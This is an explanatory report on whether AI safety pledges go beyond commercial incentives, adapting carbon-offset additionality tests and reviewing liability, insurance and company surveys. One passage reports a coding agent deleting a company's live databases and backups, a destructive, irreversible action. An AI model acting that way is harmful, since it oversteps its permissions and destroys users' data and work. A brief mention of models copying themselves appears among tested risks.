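# Testing whether AI safety pledges go beyond what companies would do for commercial reasons

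## How offset markets ask whether an effort would have happened anyway

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments, have made public safety pledges, including promises to test AI systems before release, protect them from theft and let outsiders inspect them. A company already has reasons to do some of this, because customers want products that work, courts award damages, and a bad reputation reduces sales. A pledge can therefore look impressive but change little if the company would have done the same without it.

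Regulators of carbon offsets have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. An offset scheme pays people to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and it fails when it pays for cuts that would have happened anyway. These regulators look for additionality. An effort is additional if it would not have happened without the pledge or payment credited for it.

### Credits, baselines and a wind farm

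A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, kept out of the air. A project's owner earns credits when the project emits less than a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the scheme. The owner then sells the credits to a polluter, which uses them to cover emissions above its own legal limit. The best-documented scheme is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the United Nations set up under the Kyoto Protocol to credit projects in developing countries. According to *Do Carbon Offsets really offset carbon?* (Calel et al., 2025), the CDM is the largest offset programme in the world and has supported more than $90 billion of investment in renewable energy.

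A hypothetical wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year and displaces power that would have emitted 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its owner earns 90,000 credits a year and sells them to a steelmaker, which then emits 90,000 tonnes more than its limit allows. If the owner built the farm only because of the credits, the farm's savings offset the steelmaker's extra emissions, and total emissions don't change. If the owner would have built it anyway, the savings belong in the baseline, and selling the credits raises total emissions by 90,000 tonnes a year. An auditor can't tell which case is real by inspecting the turbines, because they are the same in both.

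Hermwille and Mersmann point out that people in climate finance use "additionality" differently, for money on top of existing development aid. They note that in both uses, additionality is a sign of how serious an effort is.

### The investment test

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which runs the CDM, sets out the order of the CDM's tests in its *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012), a version it still listed as active in February 2026. A developer first lists the realistic alternatives, which must include the same project without credits, and strikes out those that break the law. If the project is the only lawful option left, and people generally obey the law in question, the project is not additional because the law already explains it.

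The next step is the investment analysis, in which the developer shows that the project would not pay for itself without the credits. If the project earns nothing except credits, such as one that burns off a waste gas, the developer only has to show that some alternative costs less. For any other project, the developer calculates the return without credit income and compares it with a benchmark, the return that an ordinary investor would demand. The usual measure is the internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the project's future income exactly repays its cost.

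Suppose the wind farm costs $60 million, runs for twenty years and earns $5.65 million a year after running costs. Selling credits at $6 each adds $540,000 a year, and the benchmark return is 8%.

| Case | Building cost | Net income per year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without credits | $60 million | $5.65 million | 7.0% |
| With credits | $60 million | $6.19 million | 8.2% |
| Without credits, income 10% higher | $60 million | $6.22 million | 8.2% |
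| Without credits, building cost 10% lower | $54 million | $5.65 million | 8.4% |

The first two rows support the case for additionality because the farm falls short of the 8% benchmark without the credits and clears it with them. The last two rows are a sensitivity analysis, which UNFCCC requires because a forecast of costs and sales over twenty years is never exact. According to the 2022 version of UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, developers should vary every item that makes up more than 20% of total costs or revenues, generally by at least 10% up and down. In this example, either change shown lifts the farm over the benchmark without credits. An independent auditor must then judge how likely such a change is, and the case for additionality holds only if the farm still looks unattractive without credits across the realistic range.

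When several investors could build the same project, the UNFCCC asks for a benchmark based on market returns, because another investor might build it even if one is reluctant. Its default returns on equity for energy projects range from 6.7% in Singapore to 27.1% in Lebanon. When only one company could carry out the project, such as an upgrade to its own plant, that company may use its internal benchmark. It must show that it has applied the same benchmark to similar projects before, and the auditor reviews at least three years of its accounts.

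Developers may instead argue that they face a barrier other than poor returns, such as a lack of trained staff. Either way, one more check follows.

### Counting comparable projects

The common-practice analysis looks at other people's projects. If similar plants are going up all over the country without credits, a claim that this one needs them is hard to believe. UNFCCC describes the step as a "credibility check" on the investment or barrier analysis. The arithmetic is in UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015):

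1. Take a size range of 50% either side of the project's capacity.
2. List the plants in the same country and size range that apply the same kind of measure, make a comparable product and started operating before the project did.
3. Strike out every plant that has registered for credits or applied for them. The number left is N_all.
4. Among those, count the plants that use a different technology, N_diff. A plant can count as different because of its fuel, but also because its owner invested under other subsidies or laws, or because its unit costs differ by at least 20%.
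5. Calculate F = 1 − N_diff / N_all, the share of plants that resemble the project.

The project is common practice, and so not additional, if F is greater than 0.2 and the number of similar plants (N_all − N_diff) is greater than 3.

Suppose 20 comparable wind farms remain after the third step, and 14 of them drew on a subsidy that has since ended. The other six count as similar, so F is 0.3 and the project fails. If the developer persuades the auditor that three more farms differ, only three similar ones remain, F drops to 0.15, and the project passes even though the wind farm itself hasn't changed. For projects outside the classes of measure that the formula covers, UNFCCC uses no threshold. The developer instead describes the similar projects and has to name an "essential distinction" that explains why they could go ahead without credits.

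UNFCCC has since written stricter rules for the CDM's successor under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. The October 2025 version of its *Common practice analysis* suggests a threshold of about 3% when the count includes everything ever installed and about 10% when it includes only recent additions. The caps range from 16% to 25%, depending on the counting method and on how poor or exposed the country is. An analyst must find at least three comparable activities, widening the area if necessary. If fewer than two of them are similar to the project, it is not common practice. Developers may now exclude credited projects from the count only if those projects registered within the past five years or have no income or savings apart from credits.

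### How well the tests worked

Ecometrica's *Investment Additionality in the CDM* (2010) calculated how far credits raised the return of each of 222 registered projects. In 26% of them the rise was under two percentage points. The wind farm in the example, at 1.2 points, would be in this group. When the rise is small, it is hard to tell with much confidence whether the owner would have built anyway, because even a small sum can tip a close decision. Ecometrica proposed that regulators reject projects below a minimum, such as two points, unless the developer can prove additionality in some other way. Credits raised returns much more for landfill gas and biogas projects than for wind and hydropower.

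In a broader review for the European Commission, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) judged that 85% of the projects they covered had a low likelihood of delivering emissions cuts that were both additional and correctly measured. Only 2% had a high likelihood. These figures are expert ratings of whole project types and count exaggerated savings along with missing additionality, so they don't show how many projects would have happened anyway. Calel et al. come closer to measuring that directly. Using data on more than 1,000 wind farms in India, they estimate that at least 52% of the approved offsets went to projects that developers would very likely have built without them, and that the sale of these offsets left global emissions substantially higher.

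The procedure let so much through despite its many steps partly because developers have private information. They know their costs and prospects far better than a regulator does, and they earn money by looking unprofitable on paper, even though they need to look profitable to their investors. Cames and colleagues therefore recommended that developers confirm that regulators and funders see the same analysis. UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (2025), part of the successor scheme's rules, now requires figures consistent with those shown to managers and lenders.

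The calculation also leaves room for judgement, which Cames and colleagues regard as a basic limit on the investment test. The choice of benchmark is an obvious example, since the wind farm passes as additional at 8% but would fail at 6.5%. This problem is worst for large power projects, where credit income is small compared with ordinary swings in costs and prices. Cames and colleagues describe this as a weak signal-to-noise ratio. The table above has the same problem, because a 10% error in the income forecast matters as much as all the credits together.

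They preferred the peer count because it draws on facts about a whole sector instead of one developer's spreadsheet, but they wanted it rebuilt. They saw little sense in using one threshold, or one rule for which technologies count as similar, for every industry. They also wanted credited projects put back in the count by default. If most wind farms in a country receive credits, leaving them out can make a common technology look rare.

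The tests worked much better for projects that destroy industrial waste gases. Destroying such a gas costs a factory money and earns it almost nothing except credits, so without the credits the owner would almost certainly not do it unless a law or policy promoted it. In carbon markets and well beyond them, it is easiest to tell whether an effort would have happened anyway when it brings its owner no other benefit.

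### From carbon credits to AI pledges

Most AI safety pledges come from frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. A company or state that has made a given pledge is a signatory to it. Seven kinds of pledge matter here:

- red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm;
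- protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model (whoever copies them has the model);
- staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to a few users, or withholds some functions, and widens access later;
- keeping customers' data in order to detect misuse;
- reserving computing power and staff for safety work;
- delaying the training of new models;
- admitting outside auditors, together with the pledges that governments make.

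The counterpart of the carbon baseline is the commercial baseline, the level of a safety measure that a firm would choose for reliability, liability and reputation alone, with no pledge. Only the part of a pledge above that level is additional. If a developer would spend 40 staff-weeks red-teaming a model to satisfy its customers and pledges 50, ten of those weeks are additional. If it pledges 30, none are, even if it later reports 40 weeks of work and says it exceeded the pledge. The baseline is likely to be too low where the danger is to people other than the firm and its customers. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and a firm has weaker reasons to pay for preventing it.

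Both offset tests have an AI version. Investment analysis corresponds to the cost test, which checks whether a measure costs the firm more than it returns. Common-practice analysis corresponds to the peer-practice test, which checks whether comparable firms already do the same thing without the pledge.

Several of the UN's rules also work well for AI safety pledges. A pledge cannot be credited with a safeguard that an enforced law already requires. Analysts should judge a decision by what the firm knew when it made it, so a practice that a company adopted two years before signing is poor evidence that the pledge had an effect. The UNFCCC also has project developers analyse separately any parts of a project that they could carry out separately. Red-teaming should be divided in the same way, because a company may test for wrong answers to customers without a pledge but test for help with weapons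 only because of one. Only an AI developer can put safeguards on its own unreleased model, so the relevant benchmark is the one for projects with a single possible investor, which is the firm's own standard, checked against its past decisions.

Other parts of the offset method do not transfer to AI safety. AI safety has no common unit, like the tonne for carbon, in which to add an hour of red-teaming to a locked server room, so an analyst can often say that a measure goes beyond the baseline but seldom by how much.

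There are also very few frontier developers. UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality* bases its list of alternatives on preferably ten facilities that make the same product, and project developers may widen the area to find them. AI companies already compete worldwide, so widening would mean bringing in other industries. With only five peers, the numerical rules give odd results. Suppose two of the five already follow a practice. The CDM formula would not count it as common, because more than three would have to follow it. The Article 6.4 rules would, because 40% follow it and the highest permitted threshold is 25%. Leaving out the signatories, as the CDM leaves out credited projects, may remove every peer. For AI, the written comparison, with its search for an essential distinction between firms, is a better model than the formula.

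In a carbon project, the credit income is a known sum, so an analyst can work out the return with and without it. Nobody pays for an AI pledge by the unit. If a pledge works, it works through pressures that are harder to quantify, such as the embarrassment of breaking it or the assurance that rivals have accepted the same burden. The cost test can show that a measure is unprofitable, but not that the pledge is the reason the firm took it, because founders or staff may have wanted the measure whatever it cost. The Article 6.4 version of the test applies only where the decision is mainly financial. UNFCCC gives public infrastructure as an example of what this excludes, and a government's pledge is excluded for the same reason.

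### Useful is a different question from additional

Showing that a measure works does not establish its additionality, meaning that the company would not have taken it without the pledge, though people often defend pledges this way. Red-teaming that finds a dangerous flaw is useful whether or not the developer had promised to do it, just as a wind farm produces clean power whether or not its owner needed credits. Conversely, a pledge may cause a company to publish a yearly document that it would never otherwise have written and that nobody reads. Evidence of usefulness comes from what the measure prevents, while evidence of additionality comes from the firm's costs, its peers and the order of events.

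Whether an effort would have happened anyway can also change over time. Cames and colleagues advised buyers to favour existing projects, such as landfill gas flaring, whose owners might stop cutting emissions once the credits ended. An AI developer may test its models thoroughly today for commercial reasons, then come under pressure to cut testing short when a rival is about to release a model first. A pledge that added nothing when it was signed would become additional if it then kept the tests going.

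## What reliability, liability and reputation lead a firm to buy

The cost test requires an estimate of how much a firm would spend on safety if it had pledged nothing. Early testing of a new model finds the worst faults and repays its cost many times over, while later testing finds less. A firm that cared only about profit would keep spending on safety until an extra dollar brought back only a dollar. Economists apply the same rule to spending on computer security.

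### Where the spending stops

Let s be the amount a firm spends each year on a safety measure. The firm stops at the level s* where

S′(s*) + D′(s*) + R′(s*) = 1

- S(s) is the value of the sales that the measure keeps because the product works better.
- D(s) is the damages and legal costs that the firm can expect to avoid.
- R(s) is the value of the reputation that the measure preserves among future customers, investors, staff and regulators.
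- The prime mark means the amount that one more dollar of spending adds to each.

The 1 on the right is the cost of that extra dollar, and s* is the commercial baseline. To find the level that also counts outside harm, an analyst adds X(s), the harm to other people that the measure prevents and that the firm would never have paid for:

S′(s) + D′(s) + R′(s) + X′(s) = 1

Harm for which a court would hold the firm liable is already counted in D, so X should exclude it. The second formula also simplifies by treating every gain to the firm as a gain to society. Keeping a customer who would otherwise have switched to a rival, for example, is no gain overall.

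A hypothetical developer has S = 4√s, D = 2√s, R = 2√s and X = 6√s, all in millions of dollars. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar returns less than the one before.

| Yearly spending | Returned to the firm | Firm's net gain | Outside harm avoided | Net gain counting outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $24 million | $15 million | $18 million | $33 million |
| $16 million | $32 million | $16 million | $24 million | $40 million |
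| $25 million | $40 million | $15 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| $49 million | $56 million | $7 million | $42 million | $49 million |

The firm does best by spending $16 million on safety, but the best amount for everyone, counting harm to outsiders, is $49 million. A pledge to spend $9 million adds nothing because the firm would spend more than that anyway. A pledge to spend $25 million adds $9 million, though it is still $24 million short of the best amount for everyone.

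The cost test has to be applied only to the part of a measure above the baseline, which is one more reason to split red-teaming into its components. The whole $25 million programme returns $40 million, so an accountant might easily conclude that the firm would have run it without a pledge, but the last $9 million of spending returns only $8 million. A modest pledge can also be cheap. In this example, the firm gives up $1 million a year and spares other people $6 million of harm.

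The estimate, like the wind farm's rate of return, is sensitive to its assumptions. If reputation is worth twice as much as the analyst assumed, so that R = 4√s, the baseline rises to $25 million and the pledge adds nothing. Nobody outside a real developer knows the value of its reputation to within a factor of two. In practice, the formula is most useful for judging which terms are strong or weak for a given measure, and so whether the baseline is likely to be high or low.

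### Failures that customers notice

Customers stop using products that visibly fail them. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, deleted the live databases of the company PocketOS Software in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. A developer whose agents often did this would lose business, so developers have good reason to test for it even without a pledge.

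Testing before release also saves the developer money directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. The company warned in it that it might discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two corporate customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Buyers that large can insist on tests for failures that would hurt them, but they have much less reason to pay for tests that protect other people.

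In theory, markets can supply the right amount of product safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that for this to happen, both the company and its customers must know how risky the product is, though customers can learn this either beforehand or by seeing what goes wrong. Customers who prefer safety will then avoid the risky product or pay less for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote the paper while working at OpenAI, doubted that buyers of AI could know enough. They noted that passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software, and that a complex machine learning model is similarly hard for an outsider to assess. Buyers who can't tell a safe model from a risky one won't pay more for the safe one.

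Some harms build up so slowly that even the person harmed may stay satisfied. A hospital could renew its contract for an algorithm every year while its doctors lost skills by relying on it too much. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register includes the case of a Polish doctor whose skills declined because of over-reliance on an algorithm. Chakravorti found one passing mention of over-reliance in the prospectus and none of lost skills.

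A firm sometimes prevents harm to strangers as a by-product of serving its customers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers want brakes that work, and the same repair protects pedestrians. Askell and colleagues also discuss facial recognition, however, which a government might buy to suppress political speech. A safeguard against that use would make the product worse for that buyer. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require such safeguards from every company.

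AI developers face both situations. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a routine task has failed its user as well as the victim, so ordinary quality control may catch the problem. But a model that competently helps a criminal write malicious software is doing what its user wants, so concern for reliability gives the developer almost no reason to prevent it.

A safeguard can even drive a customer away. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic now warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and that other customers may delay or forgo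 purchases. In such cases S′ is negative, and the firm loses sales by being more careful.

### What courts make a firm pay for

American law has a rule for negligence that closely resembles the formula above. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with no attendant aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution and

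B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. The test avoids $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the test would cut the chance only to 0.8%, it avoids $1 million, and the developer may lawfully do without it.

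L includes losses to strangers as well as to customers, so a negligence rule that worked perfectly would move all the outside harm from X into D. The invented developer's baseline would rise from $16 million to $49 million, and a safety pledge would add nothing useful. The case for pledges therefore depends on how far real courts fall short of a perfect negligence rule.

They fall short partly because a victim has to know that an AI system caused the harm, identify the system, and prove it. A person defrauded by a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. A court must also estimate P, which is hard for a kind of accident that has never happened. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody was certain who should be liable when an autonomous system injures a member of the public.

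Even so, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential legal liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps the hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A 1996 law known as Section 230 largely shields websites and social media companies from liability for what users post. Analysts at Moody's think it may help AI companies less, because their models contribute to the content.

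The threat of damages also stops growing once they exceed everything the firm owns. Economists call a firm in this position judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would refuse a precaution that cost $30 million a year and removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent more than three times that much expected harm to others.

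The largest developers own much more than this one. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the commentary blog thezvi. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion, and shareholders could lose that too. The limit therefore doesn't matter for most accidents, but it does for pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and similar disasters, the dangers many safety frameworks address. Smaller developers would reach the limit much sooner.

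### What insurers cover

Insurance affects the baseline because it determines who bears a loss. If an insurer paid every claim and charged careful and careless firms the same premium, the D term would be zero, and the invented developer would cut its spending from $16 million to $9 million. If the insurer instead inspected the firm's safeguards and priced the policy accordingly, D would remain in the form of a lower premium.

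Insurers have moved quickly to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the United States, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the ordinary business cover for injuries to outsiders. The clauses define generative AI broadly, as any machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The main clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. A separate clause deals with products and completed work.

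Lawyers quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) say more and more insurers are asking state regulators to approve the clauses. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The number of filings doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

AI coverage differs in other kinds of policy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now cover AI explicitly, but often with low limits, so a $5 million policy might pay $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers have asked to exclude every AI-related claim from the policies that protect company directors and professional advisers. Insurers most fear many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000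 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Specialist AI policies still offer only small amounts of cover. The Hindustan Times article gives a limit of $50 million for a Munich Re policy that covers errors by AI models. It also quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. According to Bloomberg Law, some existing policies apply only to a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain.

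Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses, however large. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

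For losses short of catastrophe, insurers' retreat probably raises the commercial baseline. A developer that can't pass a loss to an insurer has more reason to prevent it, and business customers who lose their own cover may press the developer for wider indemnities. Insurers that stay in the market also reward testing. An interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) says underwriters now ask for bias-testing records, evaluation results and model cards, which are published summaries of a model's abilities and limits. An insurer may later treat the information a developer provides as a warranty and refuse a claim if it proves false. A developer may therefore keep careful test records just to get insurance, and a pledge to keep them would add little.

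Policy could raise or lower the baseline. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a strong AI insurance market. According to the Hindustan Times article, some industry officials want the US government to back AI liabilities. Unless it came with strict conditions, such a guarantee would weaken the liability motive to prevent the largest disasters, where that motive is already weakest.

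### Share prices after AI incidents

Researchers can estimate what an incident costs a firm, including the damage to its reputation, from its share price. They predict the share's daily return from how the rest of the market moved, subtract that from the actual return, and add up the differences over several days. The sum is called the cumulative abnormal return.

Very little of this research concerns AI. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) covers five American companies and puts the average short-term loss at 21.04%. The incidents also coincided with a three-day fall of 0.13% across the financial industry.

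A loss of a fifth of a company's value would be a powerful motive, but the estimate is weak evidence because it averages only five companies, so one very bad week can dominate it. The five were also banks and financial firms that suffered AI incidents, not developers of frontier models, and Anthropic had no public share price before its offering. Even in the much larger body of research on cyberattacks, researchers still disagree about whether the average victim suffers a statistically significant loss after correcting for bias. A share price also reflects expected lawsuits and lost sales, so using it for R would count parts of S and D twice.

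This uncertainty matters a great deal for the cost test. For a hypothetical company worth $10 billion, a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an incident by one percentage point is worth $21 million a year if an incident would wipe out 21% of the company's value, but only $1 million a year if it would wipe out 1%.

Rivals also share a reputation, which is mostly not true of reliability or liability. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. A developer that prevents an accident therefore protects its competitors for free, and it doesn't count that benefit when deciding how much to spend.

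Each developer may then want the others to be more careful but have too little reason to pay for more care of its own. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and list conditions that make it easier to solve, including trust between developers and large shared losses if everyone cuts corners. A joint pledge that built this trust would go beyond what the companies would do for commercial reasons.

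### The baseline moves

A firm's legal duties depend partly on what other firms do. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Learned Hand held the tugs liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution.

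Courts treat customary practice as evidence of due care, but not as conclusive proof. A developer that follows industry custom may still lose a case, but it is in a weaker position if it omits a precaution its rivals all take, because they have shown that the precaution is practical and affordable.

A successful pledge can therefore raise the baseline until the pledge no longer adds anything to it. Suppose the invented developer and its rivals all pledge $25 million of testing when the baseline is $16 million. Five years later, the practice is standard, a firm that skips it is likely to lose in court, and the D term has doubled. The baseline is now $25 million. At that point, the cost test will show that the pledge adds nothing, and so will the peer-practice test, because every firm does the testing. But the pledge may have created the custom, so the analyst also needs the baseline for the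 date of signing.

A plaintiff might also use a firm's own statements against it. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". This risk gives a developer reason to keep any precise promise it makes, but also to keep its promises vague.

Competition can lower the baseline. Safety work may delay a release, and Askell and colleagues note that the delay costs most when the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. If each dollar of testing also costs the invented developer 33 cents in sales lost to faster rivals, the developer spends $9 million on testing instead of $16 million. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But in a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic describes a "continuous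 and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, Reuters reported (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

### Whether the market rewards safety

Askell and colleagues conclude that companies will spend too little on preventing harm to people who don't buy their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, also says that markets provide too little of this protection. Anthropic was more hopeful in its draft prospectus, writing that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni note that Anthropic also called the returns on its safety investments unclear, described the work as resource-intensive, and did not disclose what it spends.

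Much of the disagreement disappears once safety measures that benefit customers are separated from those that benefit everyone else. Customers can observe reliability, and they care about security when their own data is at stake, so the market may well reward both. But it may still pay nothing to prevent a release from helping someone make a biological weapon. A prospectus is also weak evidence for either position, because a company writes it both to attract investors and to protect itself from later lawsuits. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk cover what AI could cost shareholders but not the harm it could do to everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the company understates to investors how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety.

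If Anthropic's hopeful statement were true of every safety measure, its safety pledges would add nothing to what it would do for commercial reasons. The pledges could make more of a difference if its doubts about returns are justified.

Profit is not the only motive, though. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit, but they say they don't find this plausible because staff and investors care about the effects of their work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The founders will also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could approve an unprofitable safeguard over other shareholders' objections. If a company like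 this spends more on safety than the commercial baseline, the cause may be its founders' convictions and not its pledge.

### Where pledges should add most

All three commercial motives depend on the firm losing money when it causes harm. They are weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, since they have no purchases to withhold, and when the harm arrives late. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values a $100 million loss fifteen years away at about $24 million today. If victims have only a one in four chance of tracing the harm to the company, the expected loss drops to about $6 million. Society discounts later harm too, usually at a lower rate, but it suffers the damage whether or not anyone traces the cause.

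Pledges should therefore add most to what firms would do anyway where the harm falls on people other than the customer, is delayed or is hard to trace. Pledges to stop a model from giving customers wrong answers should add little, because customers complain at once and know whom to blame. Pledges to prevent misuse against third parties, or to fund research on dangers that have not yet appeared, should add more. This prediction would be wrong if developers that had pledged nothing already spent heavily on such prevention and research, or if developers neglected ordinary reliability until a pledge led them to work on it.

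## What surveys of company practice show

The peer-practice test needs a count of the comparable firms that take a safety measure without having pledged it. Researchers have surveyed AI developers' practices several times since 2023, and these surveys supply most of the numbers. They give a fair idea of which measures are common, but are much less useful for finding out why firms adopted them, because nearly every firm surveyed has made some pledge.

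### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, research risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

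The document is three pages long and has no provisions for penalties or monitoring. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies didn't say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could keep its promise to test a model and then release it whatever the testers found.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. A company scored 1 only if its own documents, public by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and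 indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% | 3 |
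| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper's text gives Palantir a zero, while its results table gives it full marks. The top score, for marking content, was raised by companies that make no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

OpenAI came first overall with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

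### What public documents leave out

A company could receive a zero in this survey even if it had done some of the work. Adobe received a zero for internal red-teaming even though it red-teams Firefly, its image generator, because its documents don't make clear which risks the tests cover. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any evidence, and they sometimes have a good reason not to, since a detailed account of how a firm guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

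A score of 1 can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child exploitation. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum on AI risks just by belonging to a consortium that a US government agency had set up.

The scores describe a single date, which is the bigger problem for testing additionality. Part of the search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a practice older than the pledge could earn a point. A pledge might also raise a company's score by leading it to write about something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish reports on what they had done for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they had changed their behaviour.

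Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that the pledge changed less for the higher-scoring group.

### Working the offset rule through

Under the CDM formula, a practice is common if more than three comparable cases share it and they make up more than 20% of all comparable cases. A first attempt to apply the formula to AI safety pledges can use the sixteen signatories as the comparable firms.

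| Practice | Companies with public evidence | Share | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a model's capabilities | 16 of 16 | 100% | Yes |
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16 | 44% | Yes |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | 31% | Yes |
| Red-teaming that covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | No |

The first and last rows fit the cost test. A company that reports what its model can do is advertising it, and Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage such reporting. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed evidence of full red-teaming, which covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

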